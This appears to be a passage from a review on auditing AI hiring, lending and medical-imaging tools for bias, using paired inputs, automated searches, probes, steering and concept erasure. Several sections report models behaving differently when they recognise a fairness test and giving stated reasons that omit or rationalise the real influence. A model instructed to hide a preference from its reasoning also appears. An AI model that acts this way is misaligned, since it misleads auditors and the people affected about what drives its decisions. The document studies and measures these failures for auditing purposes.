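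A model with no preference must still choose a candidate if the prompt forbids a tie. The models overwhelmingly chose the candidate whose résumé came first. They also preferred résumés that ended with a section on activities to otherwise identical ones without it, whatever the section suggested about ethnicity. They chose the résumé with the section 64.8% of the time when it was ethnically neutral, and 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it suggested one of the five backgrounds. An auditor who compared these résumés with one that had no activities section, rather than one with a neutral section, would have mistaken a preference for longer résumés for a preference for particular groups.

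Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious. That is reasonable for a tool that scores applicants separately, since the models' scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But a model would produce the same ratio if, for example, it chose the Anglo applicant's résumé in 72 of 100 comparisons and the minority applicant's in 28. A preference for the first position can't cause such a split if each résumé comes first equally often, so something in the text must be affecting the choice between résumés that the model would otherwise rate as equal.

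An employer with one interview slot and two equally good applicants has to break the tie. If a tool breaks ties using an ethnic cue, it harms the applicants who lose out. The audit should therefore handle ties as the employer does, and ideally test the tool both with ties allowed and with a forced choice.

Their test of yes-or-no decisions was weaker. All 20 base résumés met every mandatory requirement, and most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so no gap could appear in those models' decisions. Borderline résumés would be more informative.

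### When no comparison survives correction

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed nearly all the steps above. They were checking Martin Lukk's earlier finding that the models he tested favoured minority claimants when rating appeals for charitable aid one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If the same reversal occurred in hiring, an audit's format could determine whether a model looked biased, and in which direction.

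The researchers used 12 applications each for jobs, credit and urgent medical care, and presented every application under 40 names signalling race and sex. Across 40,726 requests, five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. For each domain and response format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names separately with white names, and women's names with men's, making 36 planned comparisons. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear.

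Applications with Black names still received slightly higher ratings than those with white names, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. The 95% confidence interval for the lending gap runs from 0.016 to 0.074 (p ≈ 0.0025), which would be statistically significant if this were the only comparison, but not as one of 36. Both gaps are in the same direction as Törnberg's result for names, so a very small advantage for Black names in ratings remains plausible.

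To show that they could have detected a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted four of known size in the medical rankings:

| Planted disparity | Disparity recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities. The intervals for the two smaller ones include zero, so the study could have missed real gaps of that size. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, and the planted disparities can't be used to rule out a penalty that small. With another 12,000 candidate placements in the hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. They could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions in lending or medicine.

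They also planted the disparities in the rankings, not in the applications. This shows that the statistics can find a gap in the models' output, but the study did not measure whether the models picked up what the names implied.

One of the study's own checks shows how easily an audit can fail to hold everything except the attribute fixed. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, a gap of 0.32 against Black names seemed to appear. Their schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

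### When the model recognises the audit

A model that recognises a fairness test may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by showing each model its earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. When the request involved four candidates with identical applications but names suggesting different races, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of purposes. Without a list, they still described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

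The models also declared a tie in all of these sets. They did the same in every set where otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore reflect the identical content rather than a preference the models hid because they had spotted the test. This version of the test can't show what the models would do with candidates who really differ.

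For that reason, the ranking results come from a disguised version, in which the four applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When they chose from a list, they identified 70% as fairness tests, but they did the same for 74% of disguised sets with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

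If the 2% figure is more accurate, the disguise worked, and the rankings are fair evidence of how the models treat names when the models don't suspect a test. But the figure measures only what a model states afterwards, and a model might respond to signs of a test without reporting them. The prompts were also minimal, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. A fuller prompt, with a description of the employer and a limit on interview places, might bring out preferences that these prompts did not.

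### Studies that found preferences

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a Manhattan Institute report, found a small preference for women. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 where it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each candidate came with a different document, such as an application letter. Every model made each choice twice, with the names and stated sexes swapped between the documents, so that any difference in the documents' quality would cancel out.

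In the favourable situations, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Without the field stating each candidate's sex, the figure was 54.1%, probably because the first names still indicated it. In the unfavourable situations, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. Race made very little difference in either kind.

If sex had no effect, women would be chosen half the time on average. A rate of 56.4% means that, in every 100 pairs, the woman was chosen both times in about 13 more pairs than the man was. Rozado describes the effect as small, but men were selected at 43.6 ÷ 56.4 = 0.77 times the rate of women, just under the four-fifths threshold.

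Rozado's prompts asked for one name and did not allow a tie. When two documents were about equally good, a slight preference for women could determine the choice, whereas on Vohra and Ravikiran's five-point scale both candidates might have received a 4. Rozado's prompts also stated the candidate's sex explicitly in the main experiment and covered many more kinds of decision. Any of these differences could explain why Rozado found an effect of sex and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. The two studies agree more closely on race, and on medical decisions, where Rozado found no significant preference for either sex.

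Both studies also found that order mattered. In Rozado's favourable situations, the models chose the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time, slightly more often than they chose the woman. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

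*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported far more disparities, with 506 everyday situations in which AI agents made different choices depending on their assigned race, gender or political ideology. In one, only 25% of the "very conservative" agents completed the census online, while every agent with another ideology did. The researchers then asked 500 American adults which of 306 of these cases most deserved review. Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases where every agent in a group made the same choice, but they often disagreed, and some accepted a disparity because it matched their own stereotypes.

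The design differs from the hiring studies in ways that make disparities easier to find.

| Study | What the model does | Are ties possible? | What differs between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rates, approves or ranks applicants | Yes, when ranking | The name |
| Rozado | Chooses one of two people | No | The name, and usually a stated sex or race |
| Alexander and colleagues | Plays a member of the group and chooses between two actions | No | A whole invented character |

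The agents played members of a group rather than making decisions about them. A model that assumes conservatives prefer paper forms is stereotyping them, but that doesn't show it would turn down a conservative's loan application. For each group, a language model wrote 20 characters with their own names, backgrounds, personalities and preferences. If it gave more of the conservative characters a preference for paper, the agents may have been acting on those descriptions. AI would still be the source of the disparity, but part of it would come from how the characters were written rather than from the agents' decisions.

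Alexander and colleagues were also looking for disparities, so, as they acknowledge, the number of cases they found is not an estimate of how common such disparities are. They paired everyday activities with the three attributes, giving 804 combinations, and generated a situation for each. If the agents' choices didn't differ enough, the researchers could try up to three more situations, and they did not correct for the repeated attempts. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about 150 apparent disparities. Chance can't plausibly explain all 506 that they found, and the groups' choices fell in the same order in more than 92% of the 306 cases that they reran on each of two other models. However, the reruns used the same characters, so they would reproduce any stereotypes written into those characters.

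### Changing one attribute in an image

An auditor can replace the name on a résumé, but needs a generator to create versions of a patient's X-ray that differ by race. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, built such a generator for chest X-rays. It compresses each X-ray into a set of numbers, and a second network shifts those numbers until they contain as little information about race as possible. A diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, then creates a new X-ray from the shifted numbers and a race label that the auditor chooses. The auditor runs the diagnostic model on versions with different labels and tests whether its predictions differ.

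Ma and colleagues checked the generated images with a separate classifier, which assigned 89% to 94% of them to the intended race. Another classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones, had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the generated images had few obvious signs of being artificial. Race classifiers separated real X-rays of two groups with an AUC of at least 0.96, but their AUC was at most 0.59 when converted images replaced the real ones for one of the groups.

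These checks show that the generator changed the racial signal and produced realistic images, but not that it left everything else unchanged. Suppose 30% of one group's X-rays and 15% of another's show an enlarged heart. Heart size is then a weak proxy for race, so a network trained to remove all information about race may also remove some information about heart size. The generator may then fill in the missing heart size according to the race label. The new image would look real and a classifier would assign it to the intended race, but the patient's apparent illness would also have changed, so a diagnostic model would be right to change its answer.

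The same could happen with how hospitals take the images. If staff X-ray one group at the bedside more often, a generator may learn to treat bedside views as a feature of that group. The method assumes that everything except the race label is independent of race, which is rarely true of hospital records. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a leftover racial signal or an anatomical error in the generated image could make the test reject a fair model or pass an unfair one, and they advise having radiologists inspect the images.

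On simulated data, where the researchers knew which models relied on the attribute, the test flagged 96.1% of the models that clearly did and 22.0% of those that relied on it little or not at all. On two collections of real X-rays, it flagged about 96% of the most reliant models and 15% of the least reliant. These figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers used the generator's own representation to decide how much each model relied on the attribute.

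If an auditor tested 100 models and 20 of them relied on race, the error rates from the simulated data mean the auditor would correctly flag about 19 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 80. Nearly half the flags would be wrong, so a flagged model needs a second test, such as one using a different generator or real X-rays matched for disease and view.

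## Finding influences that nobody thought to test

A paired-input test measures only the effect of the cue that the auditor chose to change. An audit that changes only names will therefore pass a lending tool that marks down applicants for casual grammar. Testing more cues helps, but the auditor can still test only the cues they think of. Asking a language model to explain its decisions seems to offer a shortcut.

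### Why stated reasons are not enough

A model's explanation can omit what changed its answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues showed this with small models trained to answer questions and explain their answers. They inserted words into a question until the answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the insertion. In one case, a model judged whether a description of a man in a black suit supported the statement "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the statement changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention the color.

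For the worst model on each of three datasets, they found at least one such unexplained change in 37%, 52% and 59% of test questions. They tried up to 32 insertions per question, so these figures measure how often a search can find a failure, not how often explanations are wrong.

The same thing happens in decisions about people. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

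*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates, when prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture. Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, using its built-in reasoning mode, changed its decision with the candidate's race or sex, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged either.

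Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, but they still leave out some of what influences their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's leanings. Some prompts stated the leaning in a summary, while in others the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

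When an answer followed the user's leaning, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor it if they had inferred the leaning than if they had been told it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more likely to record the decision. The study covered users' preferences, not applicants' ethnicity, but a model also has to infer ethnicity when a résumé contains only a proxy for it.

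Auditors may also miss an influence if they read only a model's final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged planted hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers, based on a keyword search. Two methods more careful than keyword search gave faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same reasoning, so such percentages depend heavily on the method used.

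*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be true of how the model reaches its answer, but it doesn't help an auditor who reads the reasoning to find unknown influences.

### How an automated search works

An unverbalised influence is a factor that changes a model's decision but is missing from its stated reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such influences that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It extends the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, but uses language models to propose and write the changes, so nobody has to train a separate editing program for each task.

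The search first sorts a set of applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that might sway a biased or dishonest evaluator. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions. For each attribute, it writes one edit that strengthens the attribute, one that weakens or reverses it, and an instruction for spotting it in a model's reasoning.

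A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, uses the edits to write two versions of each application. For sex, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and leave the rest of the résumé alone. GPT-5.2 then checks up to 100 pairs per attribute for other changes that could affect the decision, and the search drops the attribute if fewer than 75% of the pairs pass. This check removed 235 of 556 candidate attributes. Résumé length, for example, failed because the shorter versions also lost accomplishments.

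The tested model now decides on both versions of each application and explains each decision. The search counts the pairs in which the decision flipped and uses McNemar's test to check whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain. The search starts with about 200 pairs per attribute and roughly doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is very strong or if the attribute has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

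Arcuschin and colleagues account for the number of attributes tested by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by that number. This is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%.

The last requirement is that the influence goes mostly unmentioned. GPT-5 mini reads the tested model's reasoning for the flipped pairs and marks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating a detail from the application doesn't. If the reasoning cites the attribute in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the search treats the influence as verbalised and drops it. To save money, the search also drops any attribute that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the unedited applications.

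### A worked example

The counts here are invented. A search tests 90 attributes of loan applications, so each needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 90, or about 0.00056. For one attribute, formal writing, the lending model decides on 1,000 pairs:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 450 | 70 |
| Formal version rejected | 30 | 450 |

The test excludes the 900 pairs with matching decisions. Among the other 100, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the result passes. The estimated effect is (70 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

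The judging model then finds that the reasoning mentions formality in 12 of the 100 flipped pairs, which is below the 30% cutoff, so the search reports an unverbalised influence. If the reasoning had mentioned formality in 45 pairs, the effect would be just as large, but the search would not report it. The search also would not report a split of 62 to 38, because chance produces a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. That is low enough for a single planned test but not for one of 90 tests.

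### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, approving or rejecting 2,500 invented loan applications, and admitting or rejecting 1,500 invented university applicants. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). They reported 52 unverbalised influences, whose effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4.

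| What raised the success rate | Task | Models affected | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being female | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
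| Speaking Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
| Error-free English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

The total of 52 overstates the variety, because it counts each model separately and often counts several versions of the same attribute. All but six of the 52 concern sex, race, ethnicity or religion, which auditors already test. Karvonen and Marks had found the effects of race and sex by hand on the same set of résumés. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the new influences, which were Spanish, error-free English and formal tone.

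The two findings about writing style are probably the most useful of these. Every influence of sex favoured women, and every influence of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group, but casual writing and grammatical errors counted against applicants. Törnberg found a similar split between names and dialect. The penalty for errors would affect many people who learned English late.

One of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions shows how stated reasons can shift to fit the outcome. The applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The model answered each version only once, at a setting that lets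 answers vary, so this flip could be chance. The 6-point gap across 1,490 pairs is better evidence, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flips in those pairs.

About a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, which looks odd after such a strict test. This is probably because their formula treats the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants. In the worked example, the interval runs from about 2 to 6 points when the calculation accounts for the pairing, and from just below zero to more than 8 when it doesn't.

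Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict test discards borderline results. Discarding those results leaves some real effects off the list, but reporting only results that cross a high threshold tends to exaggerate the size of the effects that remain.

The findings may also be out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a paired audit of 14 models, found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favour of white applicants in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026. An auditor should therefore rerun the search on the model in use. The cost is modest, at about $5,000 in model fees for all three tasks and seven models together, or $97 per reported influence.

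### What the search can miss

In this search, o3 rather than the auditor writes the list of attributes to test, so the list includes only attributes that o3 can generate and put into words. After reading 30 applications, o3 may still miss an unusual combination of facts or a rare turn of phrase. The auditor can add attributes suggested by people who know the field.

Another remedy is to start from the decisions and look for what predicts them, which requires no list of suspected biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied models that choose the better of two AI-written responses. They converted more than 27,000 pairs of responses into numerical vectors and used sparse autoencoders, networks that break such vectors into many separate features, to find features that predicted the models' choices. But a feature that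 predicts a choice may not cause it, so an auditor who used this method on applications would still need a paired-input test for each feature it found.

Some attributes are hard to vary without changing others. To make a job applicant seem older, the search added jobs from twenty years earlier, and to make one seem younger, it cut the work history to three years. Those edits also changed the applicant's experience, so the quality check rejected the test. The absence of age from the hiring results is therefore not evidence that age had no effect on the models' decisions.

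The search can also miss an attribute by chance. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, it found an influence of sex every time but of minority ethnicity only twice. An attribute that the search misses may matter as much as one that it reports. Arcuschin and colleagues rewrote the edits for nine hiring attributes three times and tested the same model on every résumé. The four attributes that the search had flagged in earlier runs changed the interview rate by an average of 1.6 points, while the five that it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate, changed it by an average of 2.0.

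### Errors by the judging model

GPT-5 mini agreed with two human readers' combined verdict on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its errors were false alarms, such as treating a passing mention of an attribute as a reason for the decision. Suppose a judge detects 90% of real citations but also reports a citation in 20% of the cases that have none. If the reasoning truly cites an attribute in 15% of the flipped pairs, the judge will report citations in 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.2, or about 31%, of them, and the search will wrongly discard the influence.

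Only about 8% of attributes with flipped pairs had a citation rate between 20% and 40%, so a slightly different threshold would have changed few results.

To test the whole search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour particular applicants, either openly or while hiding the preference from its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. False alarms by the judge caused all six misses. But the instructions told the model to always approve or reject certain applicants, and a 3-point tendency is much harder to detect.

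The judge can also miss an indirect reference to ethnicity, for example when a model justifies a rejection by citing an activity that is common in one ethnic group.

### Invented applicants

The loan applications were not realistic, and one described a janitor who earns $156,564. They combined job, income and credit score at random, which may produce more borderline or puzzling cases than a bank would see. A small cue can change the decision in such cases, so the effects may not be the same size for real applicants. Models can also recognise an obvious audit, as Vohra and Ravikiran found, and may then behave differently.

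The search can use real applications from the organisation's own files, which would solve the first problem. The hiring task came closer to this, but it used only one job description, for a software engineer, so it can't show whether the preference for women would hold for a nursing job.

### Unmentioned and improper influences

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on a decision, whether or not it is unfair. An influence can be unmentioned but proper. When they adapted the search to an older model, Gemma 2 9B, the only unverbalised influence it reported was that applicants who asked for less money relative to their income did better, which is a sensible basis for lending. (The published p-value of 0.001 misses the study's own corrected threshold, so this is a better illustration than finding.)

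Some improper influences are stated openly, and the search is designed to leave those out. In hiring, error-free English raised the success rate by 21.5 points in a follow-up test, several times more than any influence in the table, but the model cited it in its reasoning 79% of the time. The search found no unverbalised influences for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because the model discussed applicants' backgrounds freely. It mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted it in an applicant's favour. The search dropped 69 of its 79 candidate attributes for Grok before testing whether they changed any decisions. An auditor who wants to know what drives a tool's decisions should also test the dropped attributes and keep the list of influences the model states openly.

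The Spanish result could be proper or improper, because speaking another language is a useful skill but may also serve as a proxy for ethnicity. To separate the two explanations, Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models they tested, while French and German had little effect. This hints at an ethnic component, but none of the results remained statistically significant after correction, and the comparison left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the search had found the influence.

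## Finding and removing the attribute inside the model

In the tests so far, an auditor changes a model's inputs and observes its outputs. An auditor who can also record the model's activations can check whether they contain information about a protected attribute, and can alter them to see whether the model's decisions change. This requires a published model or a cooperative developer.

### Training and checking a probe

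To train a probe, the auditor runs a few thousand labelled inputs through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict each person's group from them. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A more powerful classifier might derive the attribute by combining scattered details, so success with a linear probe is better evidence that the model holds the information in an easily usable form.

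The auditor then tests the probe on new people. If the data include several X-rays per patient, all of a patient's images must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe may just recognise patients it has already seen. As a control, the auditor can shuffle the group labels and train the probe again. Its AUC on new people should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure points to a fault in the procedure.

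A second control accounts for how well the correct diagnosis alone predicts the group, as in the earlier example of a disease that affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show that predicting the group from a yes-or-no diagnosis gives an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, here 0.60. If the probe's true AUC is above 0.60, the activations contain more information about the group than the diagnosis does. An AUC below 0.60 doesn't rule this out, so the auditor should also probe ill and healthy patients separately.

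A probe that passes these checks shows that the model represents the attribute, but the model may not rely on it. The probe learns its own weights, which are different from the weights in the part of the model that makes the decision.

### Represented but barely used

Kim and colleagues, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether image models represent patient attributes and whether classifiers built on those models use them. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through six models, none of which had been trained on that collection, and probed the activations for 24 attributes, including sex, age, race and 20 illnesses. For each attribute, they then subtracted the part of the activations that could be linearly predicted from that attribute. They retrained a linear classifier to detect each of ten findings, such as pneumonia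 or fluid around the lungs, and measured how far its AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but contributed almost nothing. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding predicted the attribute's contribution much better than ease of reading did, explaining about half of the variation across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so signs of it help a classifier detect those findings. Age was easy to read and associated with many findings, and removing it lowered the AUC by 0.012. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the attributes most strongly associated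 with the outcome in local records.

These results apply to linear classifiers on fixed activations. After the removal, a nonlinear probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use them. Hospitals also often train a model further on their own data, which could change the information it uses.

Race contributed little to detection, but the models worked better for some racial groups than others. For a typical finding, the AUC was 0.069 higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served. In the six models where Kim and colleagues removed race, this gap barely changed (0.071 to 0.070), and removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079. Linear use of race therefore doesn't explain the gap. Some of it may be noise, because the groups' average AUCs across all findings were nearly equal, ranging from 0.752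 to 0.767.

### When detectors disagree

Probes are only one way to look for an attribute in a model. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors on several models' embeddings of chest X-rays. An embedding is the list of activations a model uses to summarise an image. Some detectors were probes, some looked for clusters of similar patients, and others compared outcomes between groups. The probes found sex in most of the models but missed race in all of them, while several other detectors flagged race.

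Some of this disagreement came from unreliable detectors. When Cajas and colleagues ran the detectors on random numbers with no group difference, three flagged one every time. Without those three, the number of detectors that flagged race on MIMIC-CXR falls from five of 13 to two of ten. The remaining two are probably a clustering method and a frequency test, and the frequency test also flagged random data every time when the embeddings had 512 dimensions. At least one of the X-ray models had embeddings with 768 dimensions.

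In the Kim study, linear probes detected race in images from the same collection. The probes in the Cajas study may therefore have missed it because the sample was small, rather than because the models store race in a less linear form than sex, as Cajas and colleagues suggest. They used only about 1,500 images from MIMIC-CXR, compared with more than 180,000 for race in the Kim study. They also combined all non-white patients into one group and counted a detector as positive only if it passed a fixed threshold, so a weak signal could be recorded as no signal.

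An auditor should run every detector on random data first, and report each probe's AUC and sample size as well as whether it passed.

### Steering

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found group differences inside language models even where the models' behaviour showed none. They studied how three small models represent a user's expertise. They gave each model expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. This gave them a direction, which is a list of amounts by which to change each activation. A new prompt's expertise score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

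To check that the direction affected behaviour, they used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

They asked the models whether to hire each of 111 applicants for an IT job. Steering changed the share of applicants the models would hire:

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
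|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In a separate task, they added statements such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to work-related questions. The expertise score shifted with the user's stated group, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. In the hiring task, the expertise score again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

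An internal difference may not show up in yes-or-no decisions, because a small shift changes the answer only for applicants near the borderline. Llama 3 8B would have hired 95% of the applicants, so few were near the borderline. The same shift might matter to an employer who hires one applicant in ten.

But the evidence for these hidden differences is not entirely clear. One figure caption in the paper reports no significant differences by gender or race, without specifying the measure. In Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score is an imperfect measure of how the model rates an applicant.

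Steering shows that moving the activations along a direction can change the output, but not that the differences between groups are large enough to do so. If changing an applicant's name moves the activations by 0.1 along the direction, but it takes a push of 5 to change one decision in ten, the name probably matters very little. An auditor should compare these sizes, and push the activations equally far in a random direction to check that the effect isn't general disruption. To test more directly whether the model relies on the attribute, an auditor can remove the difference between groups and see whether the decisions change.

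### The geometry of concept erasure

Concept erasure makes this kind of change. Suppose a simplified model has two activations per person, and women average (0, 0) while men average (4, 3). The averages are 5 units apart, in the direction (0.8, 0.6). An applicant at (5, 0) is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 units along that direction, and the midpoint between the two averages is at 2.5. The eraser moves the applicant back 1.5 units, to (3.8, −0.9). It moves everyone else to 2.5 as well, changing their positions only along that direction. Both groups now average (2, 1.5).

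A linear probe can't use the differences that remain once both groups have the same average activations. Its score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a group's average score depends only on that group's average activations. Both groups therefore have the same average score.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, turned this into a general method, whose name is short for "least-squares concept erasure". Real activations vary by different amounts and are correlated with one another. LEACE first rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated, then removes the direction that separates the groups, and finally reverses the rescaling:

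erased *x* = *x* − *W*⁻¹*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is a person's activations, *μ* is the average over everyone, *W* rescales, and *P* picks out the part along the direction to remove. This method changes the activations least, on average, of all the linear methods that make the group averages equal. For an attribute with two groups, it removes one direction out of perhaps 768.

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same prediction, as measured by the usual training losses. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose every woman has an activation of 0, half the men have −3 and the other half +3. Both groups average 0, and ranking people by the activation gives an AUC of 0.5, but a predictor that uses the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly.

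Some erasure methods can make the attribute easier for nonlinear predictors to read. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that this can happen with a LEACE variant that uses each person's true label. For example, if an activation is always a whole number and the eraser subtracts 0.3 for men only, a predictor can identify the men by the decimals. A study by He and colleagues found such an increase with another method that uses each person's label. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method raised a nonlinear predictor's AUC for the attribute by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original activations. The Kim study also used each patient's label for removal, which may partly explain why nonlinear probes read sex and race so well afterwards.

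### Erasing demographics from chest X-ray models

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of two image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained classifiers on the resulting embeddings to diagnose disease in the CheXpert collection. They defined the underdiagnosis gap as an age group's underdiagnosis rate minus the rate among patients aged 60 to 80.

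| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for sex, linear probe | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| AUC for sex, nonlinear probe | 0.914 → 0.794 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| AUC for membership inference | 0.698 → 0.700 | 0.907 → 0.913 |

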